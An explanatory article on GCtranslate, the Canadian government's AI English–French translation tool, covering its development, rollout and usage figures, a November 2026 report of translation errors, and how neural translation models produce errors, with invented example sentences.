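# Translation errors in GCtranslate, the Canadian government's AI translation tool

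## What is GCtranslate, and why did the Canadian government build it?

GCtranslate is a machine translation tool for Canadian federal employees. It translates between English and French instantly, on the government's own network. The Translation Bureau, which provides translation, interpretation and terminology services to Parliament and federal departments, developed the tool and trained it on its own archive of bilingual texts. A first version went live in June 2025 inside the Bureau's parent department, Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), and the government has been extending the tool across the public service since April 30, 2026. In November, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported many translation errors in the tool's first six months.

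### Why the government translates so much

The Official Languages Act gives English and French equal status in federal institutions, so departments generally have to publish in both languages. The regulations that govern the Bureau, available from Justice Canada, set an order of priority for translation. Documents that must appear in both languages come first, including all parliamentary documents, official departmental publications, speeches and press releases. Handbooks and administrative directions for employees come second, followed by correspondence and other papers that need translating only to help an individual. Particularly urgent jobs can go ahead of others.

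The Bureau has done this work since 1934. It is a "special operating agency" of PSPC, a unit with some managerial independence inside its department. It also revises and edits texts, gives language advice, captions proceedings and interprets, including in sign languages and Indigenous languages, according to the Translation Bureau's *Mandate*. On March 31, 2026, it had 1,172 employees. The Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026* counts 683 of them as translators, including managers who do not translate. Morrison (2026) reported in *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* that the Bureau plans to cut its staff by 339 over five years through retirements and resignations.

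In the fiscal year that ended on that date, language professionals translated about 253 million words, of which 210 million were for departments and agencies and 43 million were for Parliament, where an election slowed the start of the year. The total had fallen by almost a third in two years. The Bureau translated 371 million words in 2023–24, according to the Government of Canada's *The Translation Bureau*, and about 325 million in 2024–25, according to the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2024–2025*. GCtranslate cannot have started the decline, because no public servant could use it before June 2025.

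### The drift to free online translators

The Bureau had already noticed the trend. Demand from departments and agencies fell 17% in 2023–24, even though every indicator the Bureau had showed departments producing more content than before. The Bureau concluded that public servants were taking their texts elsewhere, many of them to "free internet tools". *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (Reevely and Hemmadi, 2025) reported these findings from an internal slide deck of December 2024, which The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, obtained through an access-to-information request.

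Other officials have given the same explanation. In The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation*, a PSPC spokesperson named the online translation services Google Translate and DeepL as the kind of tool employees seemed to be using. Jean-François Lymburner, the Bureau's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in autumn 2025 that staff had been trying a translation on Google here and there, as people do on vacation (openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #3 for Official Languages in the 45th Parliament*). Zepporah Toh, a PSPC director who worked on the rollout, said in a talk that employees did not want to wait a couple of days or weeks for a text that a website would translate on the spot. The federal government's training school later posted the talk as Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026).

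All of this is an inference from missing orders. None of these officials said how many employees used free translators or how many words they pasted. Some of the work may also have gone to tools that departments had built themselves. The Justice Department began using one called JUSTranslate in October 2023 and ran about 20,000 documents through it in the first year, including tests, for a total of more than 57 million words. Justice acknowledged that the Bureau would otherwise have done some of that work. By comparison, the Bureau translated 262.7 million words for all departments and agencies in 2024–25. Only about half of JUSTranslate's first year overlaps with the year of the 17% fall, so it can hardly account for the whole drop, but it probably accounts for some of it.

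Some separate evidence suggests that staff were using AI translation before the government gave most of them a tool for it. In September 2025, the Treasury Board Secretariat, the central agency that sets administrative and technology policy for federal departments, sent a questionnaire to the people responsible for official languages across the government. Of the 136 who answered, 66% said their institution used AI for official-languages purposes, and 87% of that group said it used AI for translation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Symposium des langues officielles 2025*. For nearly all of that month, GCtranslate was available only inside PSPC. The results only partly support the Bureau's account, because the respondents were specialists reporting on their institutions and their answers do not separate free websites from tools that a department had bought or built.

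### What could go wrong with a free translator

The first worry was confidentiality. A public servant who pastes a paragraph into a public website gives that text to whoever runs the site. The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* warns that such tools often run on servers outside Canada and may keep the text they receive. Toh said more bluntly that there was no way to know where the data ended up, and that some of it might be information the government is supposed to protect.

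"Protected B" is a federal security level for information whose disclosure could cause serious injury to a person or organization. The Bureau mentions personal information when it explains why the level matters for GCtranslate. Legal files are another example. Justice Department staff may not paste documents covered by solicitor-client privilege into public cloud translators, and the department got JUSTranslate approved for Protected B material. GCtranslate has the same approval. Employees may not use it for text above that level, and Toh said the training workshops teach them that they cannot run secret documents through it. The Protected B rating concerns who can access the text, so it does not show that a translation is accurate.

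The second worry was quality. General-purpose translation tools learn from text from all over the world, while the government has its own terminology and its own Canadian usage in both languages. The Bureau's deck included photographs of the kind of error it feared. One sign, apparently at a security checkpoint, tells people in English to put their keys, coins and phones in a bin, but the French version uses *poubelle*, which means a garbage can. Another asks cyclists in English to ride single file, but the French version uses *un seul fichier*, which means one office or computer file. The deck predates GCtranslate, so the tool did not make these mistakes, and it is not certain that any machine did. Reevely and Hemmadi point out that careless use of a dictionary can also produce errors.

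The Bureau already accepted machine translation. According to the timeline in Toh's talk, it introduced automatic translation of weather alerts around 1977, and in 2016 it launched a tool to help federal employees understand texts in their other official language. In 2025, its own translators were using commercial software from DeepL and another supplier, TradooIT, but the Bureau still lacked a fast, secure tool that ordinary employees could use without placing an order.

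The government was also paying several times over for much the same thing because departments built or bought separate tools, and employees who changed departments had to get used to a different one. The government wanted a single tool for everybody. It also wanted a test case, and GCtranslate became the first "lighthouse project" of its AI strategy for 2025–2027, a project meant to teach the public service how to build an AI tool and then spread it.

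### From PSPC Translate to a government-wide tool

The first version had a different name. PSPC Translate opened to the staff of PSPC, a department of about 19,000 people, on June 10, 2025. On September 25 the tool, now GCtranslate, reached five more organizations: the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the Privy Council Office, the Department of Finance, Canadian Heritage and the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre, the agency that watches for money laundering. Joël Lightbound, the minister responsible for PSPC, announced this four days later in the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025), which is why some accounts put the launch in September. (In French the names are SPAC traduction for the early version and GCtraduction for the present one; both appear in the Translation Bureau's *GCtraduction*.)

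The project moved quickly, as Toh openly acknowledged. Senior executives had asked for a "minimum viable product", the smallest working version that employees could use, with improvements to follow. The team did not have time for all of the government's usual project reviews, and when the tool was almost ready, the cloud infrastructure to run it did not yet exist. Toh presented this as a lesson for other teams, who would need to move at "the speed of AI and not the speed of government". This approach is defensible for a pilot, which is meant to find faults while few people depend on the product. But for most of its first year GCtranslate was, by its makers' own description, a prototype, and they were still cleaning up its training data while employees used it for real work.

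A seventh organization, the Treasury Board Secretariat, joined the trial later. Its own summary of a symposium in November 2025 still counted six.

The general rollout began on April 30, 2026 and is due to continue in stages until March 2027. The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026), a news release of June 18, says the months in between were used to improve the translations, make the product easier to use and prepare for the many computer systems that departments run. On May 21 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* made it the default AI translation tool wherever it is available. By June 30, 69 federal organizations could use it. Lymburner had told MPs that the aim was to serve some 100 departments and agencies with 350,000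 employees, so the tool had reached about two thirds of the intended organizations in two months, though an organization counts as soon as its staff can log in.

### What a user does

Parks Canada, the agency that runs the national parks, is a typical example. *Discover GCtranslate* (El-Komos, 2026), a message sent to its staff on May 20, 2026, explains how to access the tool. Employees on the agency's network open it from GCXchange, an internal government site, sign in with their usual network password and, the first time only, pick Parks Canada from a list.

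From there the user pastes in text or uploads a file. The Translation Bureau's *GCtranslate*, a presentation from the pilot period, gives the limits as 50,000 characters in the text box (about 8,000 English words) or one document at a time of up to 10 megabytes. The tool accepts Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, saved emails, web pages and several plain-text formats, but not PDFs. Users can split a larger document or remove its pictures, and there is no daily cap. The translation comes back at once, and no translator is involved unless the user asks for one. A user who doubts the translation can ask the Bureau for advice or a revision (a check of the translation against the original), and El-Komos told Parks Canada staff to expect an answer within about one business day.

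In its presentation, the Bureau recommends AI translation for informal emails between colleagues, invitations to internal meetings, chat messages, personal notes and the minutes of internal meetings. It advises against it for documents in which an error could have serious consequences: laws and regulations, submissions to Cabinet, strategic plans, contracts, and anything for public release, from a health advisory to a social media post.

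### How much it translates

The government has published running totals since the launch. They come from different officials on different occasions, and most are round numbers.

| When | Words since launch | Who could use it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025, after three months | more than 60 million | PSPC | Government of Canada |
| Autumn 2025, after four months | more than 70 million | count is for PSPC alone | openparliament.ca |
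| Late 2025 | 142 million | six organizations | Canada School of Public Service |
| June 18, 2026 | more than 300 million | general rollout under way | Government of Canada |
| June 30, 2026 | about 380 million | 69 organizations | Translation Bureau |

The last two rows differ by 80 million words over twelve days. That would mean more than six million words a day, compared with an average of one million a day during the trial at PSPC. Use was certainly growing, but a more likely explanation for the gap is that "more than 300 million" was already out of date, or a cautious minimum, when the minister's office used it.

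The early average came from about 800 users a day, who translated an average of some 1,250 words each, or three or four pages. About one PSPC employee in 24 used the tool on a given day. The Bureau also reported that more than 90% of users were satisfied, but did not explain how it measured this. Satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, because many people who need a translator cannot judge the translation.

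GCtranslate has translated 380 million words, compared with the 253 million that professionals translated in 2025–26. The tool may well have produced more raw output, but the two totals are not directly comparable. The tool's total covers almost thirteen months, the last three of them in the next fiscal year. The professional total also includes Indigenous and foreign languages, which GCtranslate does not handle.

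The larger difference is in what gets counted. The Bureau's total covers texts that a department decided were worth sending to a professional, and the public will often read them. GCtranslate's total includes any text an employee enters, whether it is a briefing note for a manager or an email the employee only wanted to understand. The total also doesn't separate new text from drafts that somebody translated again after changing two sentences.

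The direction of the translations supports this. About 93% of what professionals translate for departments goes from English to French, and only 7% the other way (the Bureau excludes Parliament and its on-site translators from these shares). With GCtranslate, roughly 70% goes from English to French and 30% from French to English. That means GCtranslate has translated about 114 million words from French to English, compared with at most 15 million by professionals. Hardly any of that work can have been taken from the Bureau, which never received orders on that scale. The Treasury Board Secretariat suggests that French-speaking employees may now be writing in their own language more often, knowing that colleagues can get an English version in seconds. That would be good for bilingualism in the public service. But the shares would look the same if English speakers were pasting in French documents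 they had always received and used to struggle through.

Some work probably moved from professional translators to GCtranslate. Professionals translated about 53 million fewer words for departments in 2025–26 than the year before. Those words would make up about a seventh of GCtranslate's total even if it had translated all of them, which is unlikely because few organizations had access to it that year and many other tools were available.

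GCtranslate translated about 60 million words in its first three months, less than a fifth of the Bureau's output for 2024–25. In the talk that the training school posted, Toh said that the tool had translated four times as much in three months as "PSPC's Bureau" typically handles in a year. Taken literally, this is wrong, because four times the Bureau's 2024–25 output would be 1.3 billion words.

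Toh may have been comparing the 60 million words with PSPC's own annual orders from the Bureau. If 60 million is four times some annual volume, that volume is about 15 million words. PSPC has about 20,000 of the 350,000 federal employees, and an equal share per head of the 262.7 million words that the Bureau translated for departments in 2024–25 would be almost exactly 15 million. The comparison would also have been natural because the tool ran only at PSPC during those three months. However, the per-head assumption is crude, since a department that handles procurement may order more or less translation than most, and the government has not published a figure for PSPC's orders.

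Toh may instead have meant "a quarter of the annual volume" and said "four times", which would be an easy slip. Sixty million words is a little under a quarter of what the Bureau translates for departments in a year, so this reading fits the figures almost as well. It fits the rest of the talk poorly, though, because Toh immediately explained the high number by saying that people and machines are not comparable on volume and that employees were translating "things that never even went to the Bureau to start with". That explanation makes most sense if PSPC's staff had suddenly translated several times more than their department used to order.

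## What translation errors were reported in November 2026?

On November 3, 2026, MobileSyrup, a Canadian technology news site, reported that GCtranslate had made "a ton of translating errors in its first six months of existence". The article's headline and summary don't include the number of errors, any examples or the source of the finding. MobileSyrup wrote in the summary that the errors had "been revealed", so it was probably passing on somebody else's reporting or a government record rather than its own tests of the tool.

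The reports most likely originated with Radio-Canada, the French-language public broadcaster. On November 30, *Traduction* (Semah, 2026), an article in the Manitoba newspaper La Liberté, mentioned the tool's "lacunes récentes" (recent shortcomings) and linked those words to a Radio-Canada story on AI, errors and the Translation Bureau. The link does not show which outlet had the news first or how Radio-Canada got its information.

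It is therefore unconfirmed how many errors there were, who recorded them, which texts they were in and whether any reached the public. No published example can be tied to the report either. When the Government of Canada presented GCtranslate to departments in autumn 2025, it included the mistranslation of a bin as a *poubelle* on a slide headed "Examples of errors", but that mistake is older than the tool.

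### Which six months?

The tool's "first six months of existence" most naturally means the period from its launch at PSPC on June 10, 2025, to about December 10. The news came out almost eleven months after that, a delay that would be unsurprising if the reporting used internal records that somebody had to request.

On this reading, the errors came from the early prototype, whose training data still needed cleaning, as Toh acknowledged in the talk posted by the Canada School of Public Service. The Government of Canada says it has improved the translations since the launch. The errors would then be a poor guide to how the tool performs today, although the June 2026 news release includes no measurements of the improvement. Improving the model also does not correct the texts that employees had already translated and filed.

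The other plausible starting point for the six months is the general rollout on April 30, 2026. Six months from then is October 30, four days before MobileSyrup published, and the headline's present tense ("keeps making mistakes") fits a current problem. A journalist who first heard of GCtranslate in the spring might well count from the rollout. But somebody would have had to collect six months of errors and get them into the news within days. This reading would be the worst for the government, because the errors would be in the version that it had already improved and was giving to dozens of organizations.

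The six months could also run from the start of the wider trial on September 25, 2025, to late March 2026. The errors would still come from the trial, but from a later stage, after some of the clean-up. They would be slightly better evidence about the present tool than errors from the summer of 2025.

June 2025 is the best guess, but it rests on the wording of one summary.

### Replies

There is no known reply from PSPC, the minister, the translators' union or any opposition party to the November report. The Radio-Canada story is the first place to check for one.

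Two weeks before MobileSyrup's article, the union and two opposition parties had criticized the government over cuts to the Translation Bureau, not translation errors. On October 19, as Morrison reported, a federal union accused the government of hypocrisy for cutting the bureau while defending French-language standards in trade talks with the United States. The next day, three public service unions held a joint news conference about the cuts on Parliament Hill with MPs from the Bloc Québécois and the New Democratic Party, according to Rebei (2026), *« Le français en paye le prix »*, in the Ontario outlet ONFR.

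The closest thing to a reaction came from Jamie McLennan, president of Manitoba's association of translators, terminologists and interpreters, in an interview with Semah. McLennan complained that people keep promising translators that AI will be extraordinary in six months, a year or two years, while translators spend their time correcting its mistakes. McLennan also said that AI has a place in translation. These remarks were about AI translation in general, and Semah connected them to GCtranslate's shortcomings.

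Semah also found praise for GCtranslate in the 2026 federal budget. According to the budget, the tool had translated more than 400 million words since June 2025, and every text it generates goes through human revision before use. If so, somebody had a chance to catch each error before it did any harm. The budget presumably counts employees reading over their own results as human revision, since professional revisers see a translation only if the user asks them to.

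### What critics and officials had said about quality

Critics had predicted errors before the tool had any users. In April 2025 a group of translation professors wrote an open letter about the planned job cuts at the Bureau, which the translators' union, the Canadian Association of Professional Employees (ACEP in French), published as *Nos droits linguistiques menacés par des machines?* (2025). The professors called AI very useful, but warned that it can produce hallucinations (invented content) that are hard to detect. They also expected French that sounds like English and weaker results in specialized fields. They reasoned partly that AI generally relies on English-language data, which applies less to GCtranslate because the Bureau trained it on its own bilingual texts.

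In July 2025, a month after the launch at PSPC, the union's president, Nathan Prier, told The Hill Times that "critical nuances are lost" when machines translate instead of people. Prier added that the technology was far from able to translate complex legal or technical texts on its own, and that errors in critical translations could cost more to fix. Prier cited no mistake by the tool. The Bureau gives its own users a similar warning about such texts, so the two sides disagreed less than the exchange suggests. The November report would support Prier's warning about nuance only if it showed that nuance was lost, not just that numbers were wrong or words were left untranslated. After the wider trial began that September, Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants* quoted an expert who worried about accuracy if no human supervised the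 translations.

Officials were more confident in public. In the same Hill Times article, a PSPC spokesperson called the tool a "secure, high-quality alternative" to outside translators such as Google Translate. On September 29, 2025, Lightbound, the minister responsible, said that it provided "secure, high-quality translations instantly". The Government of Canada said in a release that day that translators had evaluated the results and would continue to do so, but it did not publish their findings. The Bureau was more careful with the tool's users. In slides from that autumn, it promised "reliable translation" in the title but told employees that they must carefully review the tool's output.

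By June 18, 2026, the government was calling the trial a "successful pilot", in a release that does not define success. In the same release, Marc Miller, the minister responsible for official languages, said that investing in such tools helped ensure that Canadians received "high-quality services in the language of their choice". This claim is surprising because the Bureau advises employees not to use the tool for anything meant for the public, though Miller may have meant that it frees translators to do that work.

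If the six months began in June 2025, Lightbound praised the translations partway through that period, and the government declared the pilot a success about half a year after the period ended. If the Bureau's own translators recorded the errors as part of their evaluation, the government probably had the results when it called the pilot successful. A list of errors would not by itself contradict that claim, since a pilot is meant partly to find errors, but it would have been a good reason to publish the evaluation along with the praise.

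## How does the tool translate, and where do errors arise?

GCtranslate almost certainly runs on a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. It builds a translation one piece at a time, choosing pieces that are probable in context, and makes errors when the probable word is not the right one. The examples behind MobileSyrup's November 2026 report are not known, so the likely causes have to be inferred from how these networks operate and from what the Bureau's own staff have written about machine translation.

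### The texts behind the model

According to the Government of Canada's September 2025 announcement, the Bureau trained the model on its own corpus of 8 billion words, which pairs English texts with their French versions. Mallette (2022), in *Hand in 01101000 01100001 01101110 01100100 with the Machine*, put the Bureau's output for 2021–22 at 360 million words. At that pace, the Bureau would need about 22 years to produce 8 billion words, or 11 if the total counts both languages, so the corpus probably includes plenty of text more than ten years old.

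Lymburner, the Bureau's chief executive, told MPs that the training data was "not just Hansard", the record of parliamentary debates, and that the Bureau has data by subject field (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #3 for Official Languages*). According to the Government of Canada's slides for departments, the training texts are exclusively Canadian content translated by the Bureau's translators. That description may be slightly imprecise. Mallette, then the Bureau's director of innovation, said in 2022 that the Bureau outsourced about 45% of its volume, so the corpus presumably contains a lot of freelancers' work too.

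Toh said in the Canada School of Public Service talk that the team spent a lot of time organizing and cleaning the corpus, because a model reproduces whatever it learns from. Part of that work is removing mismatched pairs, such as a French paragraph paired with the wrong English one, because the model learns false matches from them. Mallette also recommended removing single-word segments, since they can mislead the system.

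A less obvious problem is that some of the translations in the corpus probably began as machine output. The Bureau's translators have had neural translation since 2017, and they often revise a machine draft instead of translating from scratch. Mallette warned that if the Bureau told translators to aim for "good enough", the next models would be trained on mediocre text, and recommended correcting more than a job needs.

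Translators assess the tool's results, and the Government of Canada says it will retrain the model periodically on professionally curated data to keep the vocabulary current. A PSPC spokesperson told The Hill Times in 2025 that translators would also help refine the tool and update its lexicon. These statements don't include a retraining schedule.

### From weather alerts to neural networks

The Bureau began to translate weather alerts automatically around 1977. The alerts were unusually easy to translate because forecasters use a small vocabulary and repeat the same sentences with different places and temperatures.

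Around 2000 the Bureau added translation memories, which are databases of past sentences and their translations. When a similar sentence turns up, the software offers the old translation. A person still has to check it for details that have changed, such as dates. By 2010 the Bureau's memories had split into about 600 separate collections, which it merged that year into a single "megacorpus".

In 2016, the Bureau launched a comprehension tool for federal employees, a statistical system called Portage. Statistical translation counts how often phrases correspond in a corpus and assembles the most probable combination. A witness told the House of Commons that year that this was a matter of mathematics, not language. The witness also complained that people were laughing about the expression "it's raining cats and dogs", which the witness said nobody in the public service used. Slator's *SDL Bags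 USD 8.3m TMS Contract from Canada Translation Bureau* reports that Portage caused divisions within the Bureau.

Neural machine translation arrived the next year, at first only for the Bureau's own translators. The Bureau began trials with client departments in 2018 and had neural systems trained for its needs by 2020. Among the experiments Mallette listed, one used a custom-trained system on 700 scientific abstracts, another covered 700,000 words of legal text, and a third trained a system on 10 million words from the Immigration and Refugee Board after the Bureau had anonymized them. By 2022 the Bureau had a neural system trained for legal texts.

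For a long time the Bureau did not intend to use raw machine output in its own operations. It warned that neural translation "used alone" posed risks to the quality of the government's communications with Canadians, Slator reported. GCtranslate gives employees raw output with an instruction to review it.

The timeline in Toh's talk ends in 2025, when the Bureau was analyzing and testing large language models. These are networks that learn to predict the next piece of text from enormous amounts of writing. They can do many tasks, including translation, whereas a neural translation model only translates.

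### Which kind of model is it?

In its announcements of GCtranslate, the government names neither the type of model nor a supplier. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), the federal AI register covers more than 400 systems and records whether each was built in house or by a vendor. The register is the obvious place to look, but an "in house" entry would not show whether the Bureau had started from somebody else's model.

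Lightbound, the minister, said the tool was "developed in-house". El-Komos told Parks Canada staff that it was trained exclusively on Bureau content. If that is literally true, GCtranslate is almost certainly a dedicated translation model, because the Bureau's 8 billion words are far fewer than the trillions a large language model typically learns from. But "trained" often means adapting a model that somebody else built. The Bureau itself uses the word this way in *Using new language technologies and machine translation*, which tells departments that they can buy a tool and "train" it.

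Toh's talk contains the best hint that GCtranslate uses a large language model. Toh said the Bureau had moved from neural translation to "generative AI, which is being used today", and generative AI usually means large language models. Toh may have been describing GCtranslate, or just the Bureau's work in general.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that Microsoft is a supplier. The Bureau used Microsoft's customizable neural translation in earlier experiments, and the Justice Department's JUSTranslate runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud (Reevely and Hemmadi, 2025). GCtranslate's limits of 50,000 characters and 10 megabytes also match those of Microsoft's Azure Translator service, though this could be a coincidence, since both are round numbers. GCtranslate seems most likely to use a commercial neural translation model that the Bureau adapted with its own corpus, which would fit most of what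 officials have said.

The type of model affects which errors to expect. Many dedicated translation models work on one sentence at a time, so they easily misidentify what a pronoun refers to. A large language model can process several pages at once but may reword the text more freely. Jianfei He, Wenbo Pan and colleagues wrote in *Improve Fluency Of Neural Machine Translation Using Large Language Models* (2025) that large language models still trailed dedicated models at translation. Reevely and Hemmadi also called neural translation the older but more accurate technology. Language models have improved so quickly since then that this ranking is unreliable for the end of 2026.

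### How a neural model translates a sentence

Take a made-up example, "The committee did not approve the grant." A correct French version is *Le comité n'a pas approuvé la subvention.*

The software extracts the text from the email or document, cuts it into sentences and splits each sentence into pieces called tokens. A common word such as "committee" is usually a single token, while a rare word such as "GCtranslate" might be split into "GC", "trans" and "late". This lets the software represent any word, even a misspelled one, with a fixed list of tokens.

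A part of the network called the encoder then turns each piece into a long list of numbers and adjusts each list according to the pieces around it. The adjusted numbers for "grant" reflect that "the" comes before it and that a committee might have approved it. This helps the network distinguish the sum of money from the verb "to grant" and from a man called Grant. The network learns these distinctions from the corpus, without anyone programming them, so it handles frequent ones best.

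The decoder, the part that writes the French, gives every piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Here x is the source text, y₁ to yₙ are the pieces of the translation in order, and the vertical bar means "given". Each factor is the probability of one piece given the whole source text and all the pieces already written. The table shows the decoder's steps for the example, using invented probabilities.

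| French so far | Next piece | Probability | A competing piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Le | 0.90 | La |
| Le | comité | 0.93 | conseil |
| Le comité | n' | 0.88 | a |
| Le comité n' | a | 0.97 | avait |
| Le comité n'a | pas | 0.96 | jamais |
| Le comité n'a pas | approuvé | 0.85 | accepté |
| Le comité n'a pas approuvé | la | 0.80 | le |
| Le comité n'a pas approuvé la | subvention | 0.94 | demande |
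| Le comité n'a pas approuvé la subvention | full stop | 0.99 | comma |

The product is about 0.43. A correct translation can have a probability this low because the rest is spread over a huge number of alternatives, many of them also correct.

The French article comes before the noun, so the decoder has to write the feminine *la* before *subvention*. If it wrote *le* instead, the next word would more likely be a masculine noun such as *financement* (funding), and the sentence would still be good French. Early choices constrain later ones in this way throughout a text, so many systems keep several partial translations going at once and drop the least probable, a method called beam search.

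Training sets the probabilities. For each sentence in the corpus, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the translator's actual words more probable. More exactly, it reduces the sum of −log P over all the pieces the translators wrote. With natural logarithms, a piece that the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6.

This measure does not reflect how much a word matters. A missing *pas* and an unexpected synonym count the same if they were equally improbable, even though the omission can reverse a decision and the synonym may change nothing. Large language models use the same kind of formula but treat the instruction, the source text and the translation as one long sequence.

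### Words with several meanings

One error the Bureau shows on a slide, "Bin" translated as *Poubelle*, uses the wrong sense of the word. *Poubelle* is correct for some bins but not for others, such as a storage bin, which is a *bac*. The slide shows both words without a surrounding sentence and does not attribute the error to GCtranslate. It may refer to the security sign in the Bureau's older deck, but its wording does not establish that.

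When a model translates a single word without context, it can rely only on how often each translation occurs in its training data. This is a problem for a tool that accepts spreadsheets and slides, because many of their cells and labels contain only a word or two. Mallette advises removing one-word segments from the training corpus, which addresses the same weakness.

The "single file" sign from the older deck shows that a wrong meaning can appear near the top of a list of suggested translations. When Reevely and Hemmadi looked the phrase up on the web, the first suggestion was *en file indienne* and the second was *seul fichier*, which refers to a computer file. The first was also unsuitable, because it is a Parisian idiom that Canadian public servants would avoid in favour of *à la file*.

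### Acronyms, names and terms that change

All the translation examples from here on are made up for illustration.

Acronyms often have several meanings, and the network may translate the wrong one. "The PM approved the schedule" could become *Le premier ministre a approuvé l'échéancier* (the prime minister approved the schedule) when the writer meant the project manager, *le gestionnaire de projet*. Training on government documents could make this mistake more likely, because "PM" often means the prime minister in them. Many federal acronyms also have a different official form in French, such as SPAC for PSPC, so leaving them unchanged is an error too.

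Translation systems can mistake names for ordinary words. A weaker system could translate "Grant will send the file" as *La subvention enverra le dossier*, where *subvention* means a grant of money. The capital letter does not help much at the start of a sentence. A more capable network would probably identify the name from "will send", because sums of money don't send files, but a short note such as "Ask Grant" provides fewer clues.

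Outdated terms come from older documents in the corpus. A model might translate "homeless people" as *les itinérants*, a common choice in older Canadian texts, although federal writers now tend to prefer *les personnes en situation d'itinérance*. The older translations were correct at the time, but the preferred wording has changed and thousands of examples of the old wording remain in the archive. Retraining on recent texts helps, and it helps more if the Bureau also removes the old examples or gives recent texts more weight. Terms that officials coin after the latest training are harder still, because the model has no examples of them.

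Even correct terms can cause confusion if they vary. Desmond Fisher, a translator and reviser at the Translation Bureau, observed in the Our Languages blog's *Translation and technology* (2025) that machine translation tools often switch terms from one sentence to the next. If "manager" becomes *gestionnaire* in one paragraph and *directeur* in another, a reader may think there are two people. Inconsistencies can also come from the source text. A machine can't resolve these, as the Bureau points out, so a program with two names in English will probably have two in French.

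### What French requires and English leaves out

French often requires details that the English text leaves out, such as a person's gender. "The doctor is away today" could be *Le médecin est absent aujourd'hui* or *La médecin est absente aujourd'hui*, depending on who the doctor is. The Bureau warns that free tools may default to a male doctor. This bias can arise from ordinary training, because a network trained on text with more male doctors will give the masculine form a higher probability.

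Number causes a similar problem. "Are you ready?" is *Êtes-vous prêt?* for one man, but *Êtes-vous prêts?* for a team that includes men. Neural systems usually handle agreement well within a sentence, because the article, noun and adjective are close together. They are more likely to fail when the information they need is in another sentence or known only to the writer.

A system that translates sentence by sentence can get pronouns wrong. "The committee reviewed the application. It was incomplete." should end with *Elle était incomplète*, because *demande* (application) is feminine. The system has no noun to match "it" with when it translates the second sentence alone, so it may produce *Il était incomplet*. Because *comité* is masculine, a reader of the French would think the committee was incomplete and would have no reason to suspect the application.

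There is no public information on how much surrounding text GCtranslate uses. Users can unintentionally reduce the context by splitting a document to get under the size limit. Anything after the split that refers back to text before it then loses its antecedent.

### Meaning that disappears, changes or appears from nowhere

In the sentence about the committee, French expresses "not" with two words, *n'* and *pas*. Without them, *Le comité a approuvé la subvention* is still grammatical but means the opposite.

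A translation can also reverse the meaning while keeping the negation. "Do not reply unless the client calls" should be *Ne répondez pas, sauf si le client appelle*. If the system drops *sauf*, the French means "Do not reply if the client calls." Fisher warned that current tools still produce mistranslations that can invert an author's argument. That warning came four months before GCtranslate and was about machine translation in general.

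A system can copy the digits of a number correctly and still mistranslate it, because the words and punctuation around them differ between English and French. "$1.5 billion" is *1,5 milliard de dollars* in French. The similar-looking *1,5 billion de dollars* means 1.5 trillion dollars. The comma in "1,500 employees" separates thousands in English, but a comma marks decimals in French, so copying it unchanged literally gives one and a half employees.

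Omissions result partly from the probability formula. Every extra piece multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so a longer translation tends to score lower than a shorter one. Developers usually correct for length, but only approximately. The system might render "Staff may travel if their manager agrees in writing" as *Le personnel peut voyager si son gestionnaire est d'accord*. The French is a complete, grammatical sentence, but it omits "in writing", which could matter a great deal to an employee with an expense claim.

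A network can also add content that isn't in the source. It might translate "See attached" as *Veuillez trouver ci-joint le rapport annuel*, though the original does not mention an annual report. This is more likely when the source text is very short or garbled, because the decoder has less source information to use and relies more on the words it has already written. If thousands of letters in the corpus follow "please find attached" with the name of a report, a report is a probable continuation. Mismatched pairs in the training data also encourage additions, because they train the network to sometimes include information in the French that isn't in the English.

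### Damage to the layout

Some errors arise when the software splits text into segments, before the network receives it. If a slide has "Disability" on one line and "benefits" on the next, the software may treat them as separate segments and produce *Invalidité* and *Avantages*, each plausible on its own. The correct translation of the heading is *Prestations d'invalidité*, which reverses the word order and uses a different noun for "benefits".

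PDFs make such breaks more likely. GCtranslate does not accept PDFs, so an employee who needs one translated may copy its text into the box. Copied PDF text often has a line break at the end of every printed line, and if the software treats each break as the end of a sentence, it will split sentences throughout the document.

The software also has to move bold type and links to the right French words. In "Do not sign", the writer may have put only "not" in bold. The French is *Ne signez pas*, so the bold could go on *ne*, *pas* or both. French text also usually takes up more space than English, so it can spill out of a text box or push a table onto the next page. These faults are easier to notice than a missing condition, but they can take a long time to fix. The Justice Department wanted its own tool partly because replacing the text of a presentation slide by slide was so tedious.

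### Official texts and informal messages

Training on the Bureau's archive should help most with the government's own vocabulary. A "Treasury Board submission" (*présentation au Conseil du Trésor*) is a request for approval from the committee of ministers that oversees federal spending. A general-purpose tool might translate "submission" as *soumission*, which in Canadian French usually means a bid for a contract. The archive must contain the correct pair many times, so the model should give the correct term a high probability. Mallette reported that generic systems had shown limited benefits in specialized fields, and compared specialization in machines to specialization in translators. Lymburner told MPs that the Bureau's language professionals had found GCtranslate's translations better than those from the tools employees had been using.

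The benefit is probably smaller for the casual messages that employees are supposed to put through the tool. Such messages are rarely sent for professional translation, so the archive can't contain many of them. A model trained on official prose might translate "Can you ping me when you're done?" as *Pouvez-vous m'envoyer un ping lorsque vous aurez terminé?*, when a colleague would write *Peux-tu me faire signe quand tu auras fini?* The stiff version is understandable, but it addresses a close colleague with the formal *vous* and treats "ping" as a computing term.

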